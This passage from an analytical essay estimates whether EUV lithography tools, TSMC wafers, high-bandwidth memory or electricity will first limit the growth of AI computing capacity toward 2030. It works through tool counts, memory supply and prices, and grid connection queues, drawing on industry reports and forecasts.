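Even so, packaging is unlikely to hold AI back for long. TSMC assigns 70–80% of its capital expenditure to advanced process technologies and only 10–20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. It expanded its CoWoS capacity roughly fivefold in two years, far faster than it has ever expanded a leading-edge node. Demand for packaging may still grow faster than the number of chips, because packages are getting larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the largest area a lithography tool can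 print at once, and it is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. Packaging may therefore fall behind again for a few quarters at a time, but new fabs take longer to build.

### The EUV ceiling

Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029 the limit will move from TSMC's cleanrooms to the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines inside them. Each machine costs $300–400 million, and ASML could make about 70 a year when Patel gave the interview. One can work out from the number of machines how many gigawatts of AI chips the world could make in a year.

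The calculation starts with EUV passes, each of which is one exposure of a whole wafer. A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 of them, so the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips need

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes.

The 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Nearly all of the additional 0.9 million passes are for memory, at roughly five for each of the 170,000 memory wafers. A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives

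75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Together, those tools cost about $1.2 billion and can produce a gigawatt of chips every year. Each gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build.

Patel estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV tools. If ASML makes 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and its output rises to 100 by 2030, the total reaches about 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, that gives a ceiling of **200 gigawatts of AI chips a year**. Reaching it would require using every EUV tool in the world for AI, leaving none for phones, PCs or the memory in other computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the maximum.

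### How firm the ceiling is

ASML already plans to expand faster than Patel's tool counts imply. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Patel's increase from 70 to 80 tools is only 14%. If the 30% applies to EUV tools, ASML would make 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, more than Patel expected by 2030. Customers want even more than that, and *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that ASML is looking into a further expansion.

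This changes the ceiling only modestly, because chipmakers already own most of the tools they will use in 2030 or will receive them from ASML in the next two years. If ASML's output rises to 118 tools in 2028 and stays there, the total in 2030 is about 790 tools and the ceiling is about 225 gigawatts. If output keeps growing 30% a year through 2030, the ceiling is about 260 gigawatts.

Patel also leaves out improvements in the tools to keep the arithmetic simple. Newer tools process more wafers an hour, and ASML's suppliers are working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If every tool added from 2026 on handled 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the ceiling would rise from 200 to about 240 gigawatts. If output also grew 30% a year, the ceiling would be around 320 gigawatts.

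The number of passes per gigawatt isn't fixed either. TSMC's first version of 3 nm used far more EUV layers than the cheaper version that replaced it, so process engineers have some room to reduce the number. Future chips with more memory would raise it again. Nobody knows yet which effect will be larger, and a figure of 3.5 tools per gigawatt for 2030 could easily be off by a third.

The most important assumption is AI's share of the tools. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts Patel expects for 2026 would occupy about 70 tools, or a fifth of those in place by the end of the year. AI companies could therefore get about five times as much capacity by taking over the rest. The table compares two versions of the ceiling with the new AI capacity needed each year to keep annual chip output, measured in computing power, growing 2.5× a year. Since computation per watt improves 1.3× a year,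 that new capacity, measured in gigawatts, has to grow 1.9× a year.

| Year | Gigawatts needed | Ceiling with Patel's tool counts | Ceiling if ASML's output grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 40 | 120 | 125 |
| 2028 | 75 | 145 | 160 |
| 2029 | 140 | 175 | 200 |
| 2030 | 270 | 200 | 260 |

With Patel's tool counts, AI would need about 80% of the world's EUV capacity in 2029 and more than all of it in 2030. With ASML's faster plans, it would still need slightly more than all of it in 2030. If throughput also improved, capacity would be enough for 2030 but not 2031. Because the need nearly doubles each year, even a large error in estimated capacity changes the date when AI's need exceeds it by only a year or so.

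The table therefore supports Patel's claim that lithography becomes the limit around the end of the decade, but it uses Patel's own figures for the starting point and the tools per gigawatt. It also assumes nothing else slows AI growth first. If memory, electricity or money holds growth well below 2.5× a year, AI companies may not reach the EUV ceiling until well into the 2030s.

### Whether TSMC and ASML were merely cautious

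One objection is that the shortage reflects past decisions by TSMC and ASML rather than a physical limit. Both companies could have expanded earlier, and they may catch up now that they see the demand.

The record supports the first half of this claim. The AI building boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's yearly capital expenditure did not exceed its previous peak until 2025. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026), TSMC had kept this spending at around 30% of revenue for three years. It had the money to spend more. At the end of September 2026, it held about $126 billion in cash and securities, twice its planned capital expenditure for the year.

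ASML misjudged demand too. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to fall below 2025 sales. At that time it projected sales of €44–60 billion for 2030, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*. A year later, AiSeek's *ASML’s third-quarter sales hit a record €11.7 billion, up 55%* (2026) reported that the company forecast sales of €44–45 billion for 2026, which would put it at the bottom of its 2030 range four years early. These sales include older types of machine and service work, so they don't show how many more EUV tools ASML shipped, but evidently the company could grow much faster than it had told investors.

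TSMC had reason to be cautious. Several AI companies may be planning to win the same customers, in which case their forecasts can't all come true. Wei told analysts that every customer was honest, but that "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC has sent staff to check on the construction and power supply of American data centers, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. It would also bear most of the loss if a fab sat empty, while much of the gain from a full fab would go to Nvidia and the AI companies. TSMC says it avoids sudden large price increases because they could drive customers out of business. That policy also weakens its incentive to build ahead of demand.

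TSMC has now become bolder, raising its 2026 capital expenditure plan from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion by July. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the July range still stood in October. That range is about 35% of the revenue TSMC expects this year. For 2027, 张 cites an average analyst forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. Nearly 20 TSMC fabs are under construction, and the company plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years, including plants for advanced packaging. Part of July's increase will not produce more wafers, though, because it covers higher tool prices, which Wei gave as the second reason for the increase.

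The new spending won't remove the limit before about 2028, since a fab that TSMC starts today will open in late 2028 or 2029. ASML may take just as long to expand. Patel says that each EUV tool contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and that probably fewer than a thousand people at the German company Carl Zeiss work on the optics. He adds that ASML has to take each finished machine apart, fly it to the customer and spend many months reassembling it. In July TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but in October he described the supply of equipment as tight, although TSMC had arranged its orders well in advance.

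Wafers are short in 2026 because of caution, and they will stay short for two or three more years because new capacity takes time to build. The objection is much stronger for the years after 2029, because TSMC and ASML will have had time to respond to the demand they see now. How much they can build by then will depend on how far they depart from their current plans.

Forecasts of which input will bind first also have a poor record. In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to limit the growth of AI training first and chip manufacturing second. Within manufacturing, it worried about packaging and memory rather than logic wafers. Two years later TSMC's chief executive named TSMC's own wafers as the bottleneck. Patel's forecast for 2028 or 2029 may also prove wrong, although it has the advantage of being based on the supply of machines that take years to make and that analysts can count.

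### How fast chip output could grow

AI chip output, measured in computing power, is the product of wafer output, AI's share of the wafers and computing power per wafer. The 1.3× yearly gain in computation per watt is a reasonable stand-in for growth in computing power per wafer, as long as the number of wafers needed per gigawatt stays about the same.

On TSMC's July call, a Goldman Sachs analyst recalled a company chart that showed combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity growing about 25% a year through 2027, and 2 nm capacity growing about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei answered that the numbers were now bigger. In October, TSMC said that its 2 nm capacity would more than double in 2027. But 2 nm brought in only 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, compared with 61% for 3 nm and 5 nm together, so the slower rate still has more effect on the total. A range of 1.25× to 1.4× a year seems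 fair for growth in leading-edge wafers. TSMC's revenue is growing 1.44×, partly because its customers are moving to more expensive wafers, so wafer output is probably growing more slowly.

| Period | Wafer output | AI's share | Computing per wafer | AI chip output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027, AI's share of 3 nm rising from 60% to 86% | 1.25–1.4× | 1.43× | 1.3× | 2.3–2.6× |
| Once AI's share stops rising | 1.25–1.4× | 1× | 1.3× | 1.6–1.8× |

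The growth rate in the first row is close to the 2.5× a year at which sales of AI computing have been growing. Some of the agreement is luck. The calculation ignores the 5 nm wafers that AI companies give up as they move to 3 nm, which makes its growth rate too high, but a 3 nm wafer may yield considerably more computing than the 1.3× trend implies, which would make it too low. Still, TSMC's current plans appear to be enough to sustain recent growth through 2027, as long as AI companies keep taking wafers from TSMC's other customers.

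At 3 nm this can continue until about 2028. The 2 nm lines will probably extend it by a year or two, as phone makers move to them first and AI companies then outbid them. After that, growth in chip output would fall to the 1.6–1.8× in the second row. If EUV tools are the limit by then, Patel's tool counts imply slightly slower growth. Adding about 100 tools to 600 would raise wafer capacity by 17% in 2030. Combined with the gain in computing per wafer, that would allow chip output to grow 1.5×. If ASML instead increases its production by 30% every year, the number of tools would grow 1.28× a year and chip output about 1.7×.

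## The case that high-bandwidth memory binds first

Adding processors adds little research labor if they are often idle because data hasn't arrived from memory. An AI agent that writes code and reads results makes heavy use of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. If their output grows more slowly than TSMC's output of processors, HBM supply will limit the number of researcher-equivalents.

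### Why writing an answer strains memory

When a model writes an answer, each fetch of its weights yields only one new token per user, so the chip does much less arithmetic per byte moved than when the model reads a prompt. Larger batches let more users share each fetch of the weights. But each user needs a separate KV cache, which holds the "keys" and "values" for earlier tokens, so larger batches don't reduce the amount of cache data fetched per user.

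Epoch AI worked out how long each step takes when a rack of 72 GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6. In the table, B is the number of users in the batch, and each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

| Step | Time for arithmetic | Time for moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1 ms × B | 0.9 ms + 0.0005 ms × B |
| Writing the answers | 0.5 ms × B | 868 ms + 0.5 ms × B |

When the steps overlap, the batch takes as long as the larger of the two column totals. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 ms and the data 919 ms, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 80% of the time. Adding users spreads the time spent fetching the weights across more of them, until the batch reaches about 870. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer.

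Real racks don't reach these speeds. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects delays in communication between chips. Dividing the times in the table by these efficiencies moves the crossover from 870 users to about 4,500. Speculative decoding lowers it again, but memory evidently limits output over a wider range of user counts than the rated speeds suggest.

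### Long research tasks

Epoch AI estimates the token output of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. When the input grows sixteenfold, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, the estimate falls fortyfold, from 20 billion tokens a second to 0.5 billion.

Most of the fall comes from added computation, so it is weaker evidence for a memory limit than it looks. A model compares each token of the prompt with all the earlier ones, so the computation needed to read a prompt grows faster than its length, while the cache grows only in proportion to it. In Epoch AI's formulas, the crossover drops from about 870 users to 130 when the input grows to 25,000 tokens. Epoch AI still describes long requests as more deeply memory-bound, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

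However, the formulas assume that the rack processes every prompt from scratch, which is rarely true for agents. After each step, an agent sends its whole history back to the model, nearly all of it unchanged. If the server has kept the cache, it needs to process only the new part. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, recorded 393 coding sessions at SemiAnalysis and replayed them on different chips. In their runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 tokens of input. Servers could retrieve more than 95% of the input from caches.

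Reusing the cache saves most of the arithmetic, but the server must store it between steps. At Epoch AI's figure of 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, a session of 88,000 tokens needs about 3 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 12.9 terabytes of HBM left after loading Kimi K2.6, enough for 46,000 sessions of 8,000 tokens, 4,200 of 88,000 or 1,350 of 272,000. Research agents probably resemble these coding agents, with even longer histories, so the number that can run at once depends on the capacity and speed of HBM.

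The replayed sessions also suggest how much extra memory helps. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200, but a B300 server had room for the caches of nearly twice as many tokens (43 million, against 22 million on a B200 server), presumably because the weights take up the same space on both. The B300 server found 91% of its input in HBM with 384 sessions running, while the B200 server found 73% with only 196. The extra memory raised output per chip, but output per dollar was about the same on both chips.

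### Three makers with little room to expand

HBM is fast because each stack has a very wide connection to the processor. According to Patel, a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, sends 2,048 bits at a time and delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, at least twenty times what ordinary memory could deliver along the same length of the chip's edge.

This speed takes a lot of silicon. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4 will bring the ratio close to four. A memory maker therefore gives up three or four bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM. HBM4E will probably raise the ratio further. According to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026), a Korean report on Samsung's October earnings call, HBM4E and HBM5 have larger dies than their predecessors and need more steps to lay down metal wiring.

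Memory makers can't easily add wafer capacity because they stopped building fabs when memory prices were low. Patel says they were losing money in 2023 and took three to six months to start construction after prices recovered. He therefore expects no meaningful new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, they are fitting more tools into existing buildings, and Micron has bought a Taiwanese fab that made older types of chips.

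The table shows each maker's position in autumn 2026. The SK Hynix figures come from *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026), and the Samsung figures from 권. Micron's sales and contract details come from *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* (鲍, 2026), and its Idaho date from MarketBeat (2025).

| Maker | Output already sold | Long-term contracts | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | DRAM and HBM, effectively through 2029 | 14 customers, over half of 2027–28 capacity | M15X fab at full capacity by the end of 2026; new fabs at Yongin and Cheongju |
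| Samsung | All HBM for 2027 | 10 customers, 10 more in talks | 76.8 trillion won of chip investment in 2026 |
| Micron | Over 75% of 2027 output | 26 agreements, with about $150 billion still to deliver | First wafers from Idaho in mid-2027 |

SK Hynix uses "sold" more loosely than the others do, counting volumes it is still negotiating. Its signed contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

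China could in time provide a fourth supplier. Because US export controls keep most foreign HBM out of the country, a Chinese memory company that learned to make it would have ready buyers at home. Its output would probably go into Chinese AI chips first. That would raise the world's total computing power but do little for Nvidia or Google, which can already buy nearly everything the three existing makers produce.

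### Prices and deposits

Memory makers' profits have risen to levels more typical of software companies. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026 (Hsiao, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, 2026). Samsung's chip business earned 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion, or 72% (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026). Micron's gross margin, which is calculated before subtracting research and administrative costs, reached 87% (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). The rise since 2023 must come mainly from demand outgrowing supply rather than from a lack of competition, because the same three companies dominated the market that year, when memory makers were losing money.

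SK Hynix also says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, though orders tend to overstate demand in a shortage. Cash deposits are stronger evidence, and 鲍 reports that they make up most of the $32 billion in financial commitments from Micron's customers, with some contracts running to 2031. Samsung and SK Hynix customers also had good reason to sign early, because prices are still rising.

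The research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). At those prices, the 288 gigabytes of HBM on a chip such as the B300 would go from about $3,850 to $8,500. Patel estimated in March that memory accounted for about a third of large technology companies' 2026 capital expenditure. By August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put memory and storage chips at 47% for 2026 and 68% for 2027.

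TrendForce expects total capital expenditure to grow 50% in 2027, so if memory's share rises to 68%, spending on everything else must fall by about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with TSMC's plans to ship many more AI chips, and the 68% may well be too high. Even with a smaller rise, part of any increase in AI spending now pays for more expensive memory instead of more computers.

### Taking memory from phones and PCs

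AI companies could get more HBM if people bought fewer phones and PCs, and rising memory prices are already discouraging those purchases. Patel estimates that an iPhone has 12 gigabytes of DRAM, which used to cost $3–4 per gigabyte and had reached about $12 by March, adding roughly $100 to the cost of the phone. The increase affects cheap phones more because memory makes up more of their cost. Patel's colleagues in Asia saw Xiaomi and Oppo halving production of low-end and mid-range phones.

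Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer shipments in 2026 would free memory bits equal to almost 80% of that year's demand for HBM. But these are bits of ordinary memory, and the same wafers would yield only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM. The last column below corrects for this.

| Fall in consumer shipments | Share of all DRAM demand freed | HBM those wafers could yield, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
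|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 14% | 40–53% |

Even if shipments halved, AI companies would gain only about half a year's supply of HBM. Chiam and colleagues expected a fall of only 10–15% and believed memory makers had already planned for it.

SemiAnalysis's estimates differ on how much memory AI companies could take from consumer devices. If halving consumer shipments frees 14% of DRAM, consumer devices must use about 28% of it, but Patel put their share at more than half in the same month. He also expected phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to about 800 million in 2026 and to 500–600 million in 2027, a much larger drop than 10–15%. If Patel is right about both, AI companies could gain considerably more HBM than the table shows, though the cheap phones that stop selling first contain the least memory.

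Memory makers also need an incentive to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. In March, ordinary DRAM was about as profitable as HBM, or more so, because HBM prices were fixed in earlier contracts. AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. The main processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. Much higher HBM prices for 2027 have strengthened the incentive to switch. According to *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* (卜, 2026), a Samsung executive expects HBM to take nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2027, up from about 20% now.

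### Smaller caches and shorter stacks

Model designers can reduce the need for memory, as they did with Kimi K2.6's compressed cache. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 goes further by using a method called GatedDeltaNet in some layers to replace the growing cache with a fixed-size record, so a long history takes no more memory there than a short one. If designers extended this to most layers without making the model worse at recalling details, long research tasks would need far less HBM.

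Operators can also move caches to ordinary DRAM when a session is inactive. In the test by Quilici and colleagues, the B200 server recovered nearly 20% of its input this way. The method works best with 1.5 to 3 times as much ordinary DRAM as there is HBM for caches. The same companies make both, but ordinary DRAM takes much less wafer area per bit, so offloading saves wafers as long as the DRAM has no more than about three times the capacity of the HBM it replaces.

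Developers have used some of these savings to build larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, up from 1 trillion in its predecessor, K2.6, and is too large for a server with eight B200 chips. Nobody knows whether future research agents will need more or less memory per researcher-equivalent than today's.

Chip designers are also learning to stretch the supply of HBM. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that Nvidia lowered the required bandwidth of Rubin's memory by 13% so that more of the makers' output would qualify. Designers are considering stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. With 120 memory dies, a maker can build ten stacks of twelve or fifteen stacks of eight. The total capacity is the same, but the fifteen stacks should provide 50% more bandwidth, because a stack's bandwidth depends on the width and speed of its connection,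 not its height.

Shorter stacks cost about 10–20% more per gigabyte, according to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026), because each needs its own base die. If designers keep the same number of stacks on each processor, using all fifteen also requires 50% more processors, and therefore 50% more logic wafers and packaging, which are also scarce. Shorter stacks therefore help most when only memory is scarce.

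### Whether high prices will end the shortage

The memory market has always gone through booms and busts. High prices lead makers to build fabs, the fabs open together, and prices collapse. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026).

The makers expect the shortage to last. Micron thinks 2027 and 2028 will be tighter than 2026, Samsung expects supply to stay tight through 2028, and SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. They have an interest in telling customers this while they negotiate prices. But Sigmaintell's forecast of a narrower gap still implies a shortage, and it covers memory as a whole, not HBM alone. HBM buyers will find little relief in 2027, because Samsung has sold its entire output for the year and Micron has sold most of its HBM.

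Memory supply after 2027 is less certain. Micron plans to spend $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which began in September, and more in the second half. Most of the increase will go into buildings, which take the longest to finish. SK Hynix also expects to spend considerably more in 2027, but *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that the company's managers warned that more fabs won't bring an equal increase in supply, because advanced products need more process steps and shrinking circuits adds fewer bits than it used to.

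SK Hynix is also keeping the option to slow down. It will build the shells of its new fabs early but open their cleanrooms in stages and install tools only as demand requires. This should reduce the risk of a glut. If demand stays high, the company can also add capacity without first waiting two years for a building, so the shortage could ease fairly quickly from 2028, provided toolmakers can deliver.

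New designs of DRAM could eventually get many more bits from each wafer. Today's memory cells take up an area of 6F², where F is the smallest feature the process can make. A 4F² cell would take a third less area, so up to 50% more cells would fit on the same wafer. After that, makers hope to build cells in many layers on a single die, as they already do for flash storage. Patel thinks this 3D DRAM is very likely to arrive by the end of the decade or early in the next. It would yield many more bits from each pass through an EUV machine. But makers would have to replace much of the equipment in their fabs, and SK Hynix plans to use 6F² for as long as it can while it develops the other two designs. EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026) gives Micron's roadmap, with HBM4E in 2027 and HBM6 in 2030. Neither new cell design is likely to add much HBM before then.

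### How fast HBM supply could grow

By Epoch AI's figures, the world's memory bandwidth has been growing faster than its arithmetic capacity, which seems to count against a memory limit, but much of that growth came from two sources that can't last. US chip designers took over HBM that had previously gone to China, and manufacturers shifted wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. The first source has nearly run out, and the second will shrink as HBM's share of wafers rises.

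A rough forecast for 2027 starts with total DRAM output. SK Hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25%, presumably measured in bits. That growth includes the loss from shifting a tenth of all wafers to HBM, which lowers the total by about 8%. With an unchanged mix of products, output would have grown about 1.35×. HBM's share of the wafers rises by a factor of up to 1.5, while the move to HBM4 raises the area per bit by perhaps 10–30%. Together these give

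1.5 × 1.35 ÷ (1.1 to 1.3) ≈ 1.6 to 1.8.

The lower end seems more likely. According to industry estimates that 卜 cites, Samsung will raise the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from about 180,000 to 250,000, a factor of only 1.4.

Bandwidth will grow faster than capacity. Rubin has the same 288 gigabytes of memory as the B300, which gets 8 terabytes a second. Nvidia planned for Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks to deliver about 22 terabytes a second, and they would still deliver about 19 after the reported cut. Samsung expects HBM4 and HBM4E to rise from about 40% of its HBM shipments to 80% in 2027. If the other makers follow, average bandwidth per bit will rise by a factor of about 1.4. The gain is smaller over the longer period from the B200 to Rubin, when bandwidth per gigabyte rose about 1.2–1.3× a year.

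| Period | HBM output in bits | Bandwidth per bit | Bandwidth of HBM sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027, HBM's share of DRAM wafers rising from 20% to nearly 30% | 1.6–1.8× | 1.4× | 2.2–2.5× |
| Once HBM's share stops rising | 1.25–1.35× | 1.2–1.3× | 1.5–1.8× |

The second row assumes that total DRAM output keeps growing at about its 2027 pace, but a wave of new fabs in 2028 could make output grow faster.

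Measured in bandwidth, these rates are close to the growth in chip output that TSMC's plans allow (2.3–2.6× for 2027 and 1.6–1.8× later), and the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. But if long-running agents fill the memory with their caches, capacity matters more than bandwidth, and HBM looks like a much tighter limit than chip output. The supply of memory for AI researchers would then grow by at most 1.8× in 2027, unless designers find ways to store a long history in less space.

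HBM's share of DRAM wafers can keep rising after 2027. Micron expects demand for HBM to outgrow demand for other DRAM through 2028. Raising the share from 30% to 60% would double HBM output again, but AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, so HBM can't take all of the remaining wafers. If its share keeps growing by half each year, it will pass 60% in 2029, about when AI companies run out of phone makers' wafers to take over at TSMC.

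## The case that electricity binds first

Even with enough processors and memory, an AI company needs a building with power and cooling before its servers can provide any research labor. Those who expect electricity to bind first argue that companies can buy chips faster than utilities can connect the data centers that house them. Spare electricity in one region also rarely helps a data center in another, whereas a company can move chips to any site.

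### Chips in warehouses

The best-known evidence comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who talked about unpowered chips on a podcast in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes the remarks. Nadella called power the biggest issue, but gave the immediate problem as "I don't have warm shells to plug into," meaning empty data center buildings that already have power and cooling. He was therefore complaining about slow construction as well as the electricity shortage in the article's title. OpenAI's Sam Altman took a similar view at about the same time, in an interview whose published summary calls energy the binding constraint (Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025)).

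Business Insider obtained internal emails showing that Amazon stores racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips in warehouses because some of its US sites lack the power to turn them on. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of these racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice."

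Amazon's idle chips probably amount to at most a few percent of the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects the United States to add in 2026. Patel puts the price of a complete gigawatt at about $50 billion, and the racks are only part of that, so $3 billion a month buys racks for perhaps 1 gigawatt a year. Many of those racks will go into service soon after they arrive.

The emails are also evidence that chips are scarce. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data center. It now pays earlier, which ties up billions of dollars in hardware it can't use. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn attributes the change to competition for Nvidia's chips, which is so intense that a buyer who waits may lose them. Amazon appears to be short of both inputs. One of its executives told staff that the cloud business had promised in 2023 to end its capacity shortage by 2027, but that demand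 will still exceed capacity that year.

Some sites never get their chips. In October 2026 Microsoft gave up its contract for a planned data center in Loughton, near London, which was due to run 23,040 GB300 chips on 50 megawatts from 2027. The local network operator had said enough power might not arrive until the early or mid 2030s, because it depends on upgrades to the national grid (Ad Valorem's *Microsoft Walked Away From 23,040 GPUs Because the Grid Had No Power* (2026)). Microsoft said the decision concerned a single site, and the chips can be used elsewhere.

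### Waiting for a connection

New power plants also face long delays. The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in its *Queued Up* series that a typical plant finished in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its connection request to operation, compared with under two years in 2008. Part of the delay comes from waiting for equipment. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Turbines for gas plants are also scarce, and Patel says that part of Google's 2026 spending goes to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

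In Britain, 315 data center projects are waiting for grid connections. Their requests total about 73 gigawatts, while the country's demand peaks at about 45. Many will never be built, since a place in the queue costs far less than a data center.

The clearest sign of a shortage in the United States comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. In the latest one, on July 14, 2026, the price hit its cap of $325 per megawatt per day, and PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement for the year starting in June 2028 (PJM (2026)). The previous auction, which fell about 6,500 megawatts short, was the first to miss the requirement across PJM's whole region. The high price in the latest auction attracted only about 525 megawatts from new plants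 and upgrades, down from 774 in the auction before, according to Utility Dive.

The cap makes it hard to tell how much AI companies would pay. At $325 per megawatt per day, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year. A gigawatt of AI chips rents for $10–13 billion a year, so the capacity costs about 1% of the chips' rental price. AI companies could afford far more, but every customer on the grid pays the auction price, and PJM agreed to the cap with its states' governors partly to protect households. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers.

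With this kind of shortfall, PJM will hold a reserve of 14.7% instead of its 20% target and accept a higher risk of outages, but it won't necessarily have to turn customers away. The shortfall also depends on a forecast of data center demand, and that forecast is already coming down. PJM planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 megawatts, which would open in March 2027 under its amended proposal. Then utilities cut their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the bank Jefferies said the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts (Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In that case, more than 90% of the gap would have come from projects that utilities no longer count on.

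State ratepayer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to go further and postpone its December auction until it removes data centers from the forecast (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argue that consumers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily. Even so, PJM's supply is growing slowly relative to the demand it may face. Its total generating capacity rose by 1.3 gigawatts between the last two auctions, while PJM thinks data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

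### From chip power to power plants

A gigawatt of AI capacity requires more than a gigawatt of power plants, because some electricity is lost in transmission and voltage conversion and some is used for cooling. Patel adds 20–30% for these. Grid operators also keep spare plants for peaks and breakdowns, and PJM aims for 20% more capacity than its forecast peak demand. The steps for 100 gigawatts of chips and servers are as follows.

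| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 100 GW | 100 GW |
| Adding 20–30% for losses and cooling | 120 GW | 130 GW |
| Adding a 20% reserve | 144 GW | 156 GW |
| If plants also deliver only 90% of their rated output | 160 GW | 173 GW |

Patel mentions both the reserve and the 90%, but applying both to PJM's grid probably counts some downtime twice. PJM's 20% is an installed reserve margin, which measures plants at full rated output and so already allows for breakdowns. About 1.5 gigawatts of power plants per gigawatt of chips is a reasonable rule for a grid. A data center that relies entirely on its own generators may need more because it can't draw on its neighbors' spare plants.

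Actual data centers may also waste more power than Patel assumes. Patel's 20–30% addition implies that chips and servers receive 77–83% of a site's power. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the share doing AI work can be as low as 60%, with failures and restarts wasting about 10%. This waste reduces the research labor from each gigawatt. It doesn't imply that a site needs more power plants for the same number of chips, because chips still draw power when they repeat failed work.

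### Forecasts for 2030

In a joint 2025 forecast, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found it plausible that AI capacity would exceed 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Over 50 gigawatts of that would be in the United States, which had about 5 at the time. The two groups based the forecast on trends in chip production and spending and did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power.

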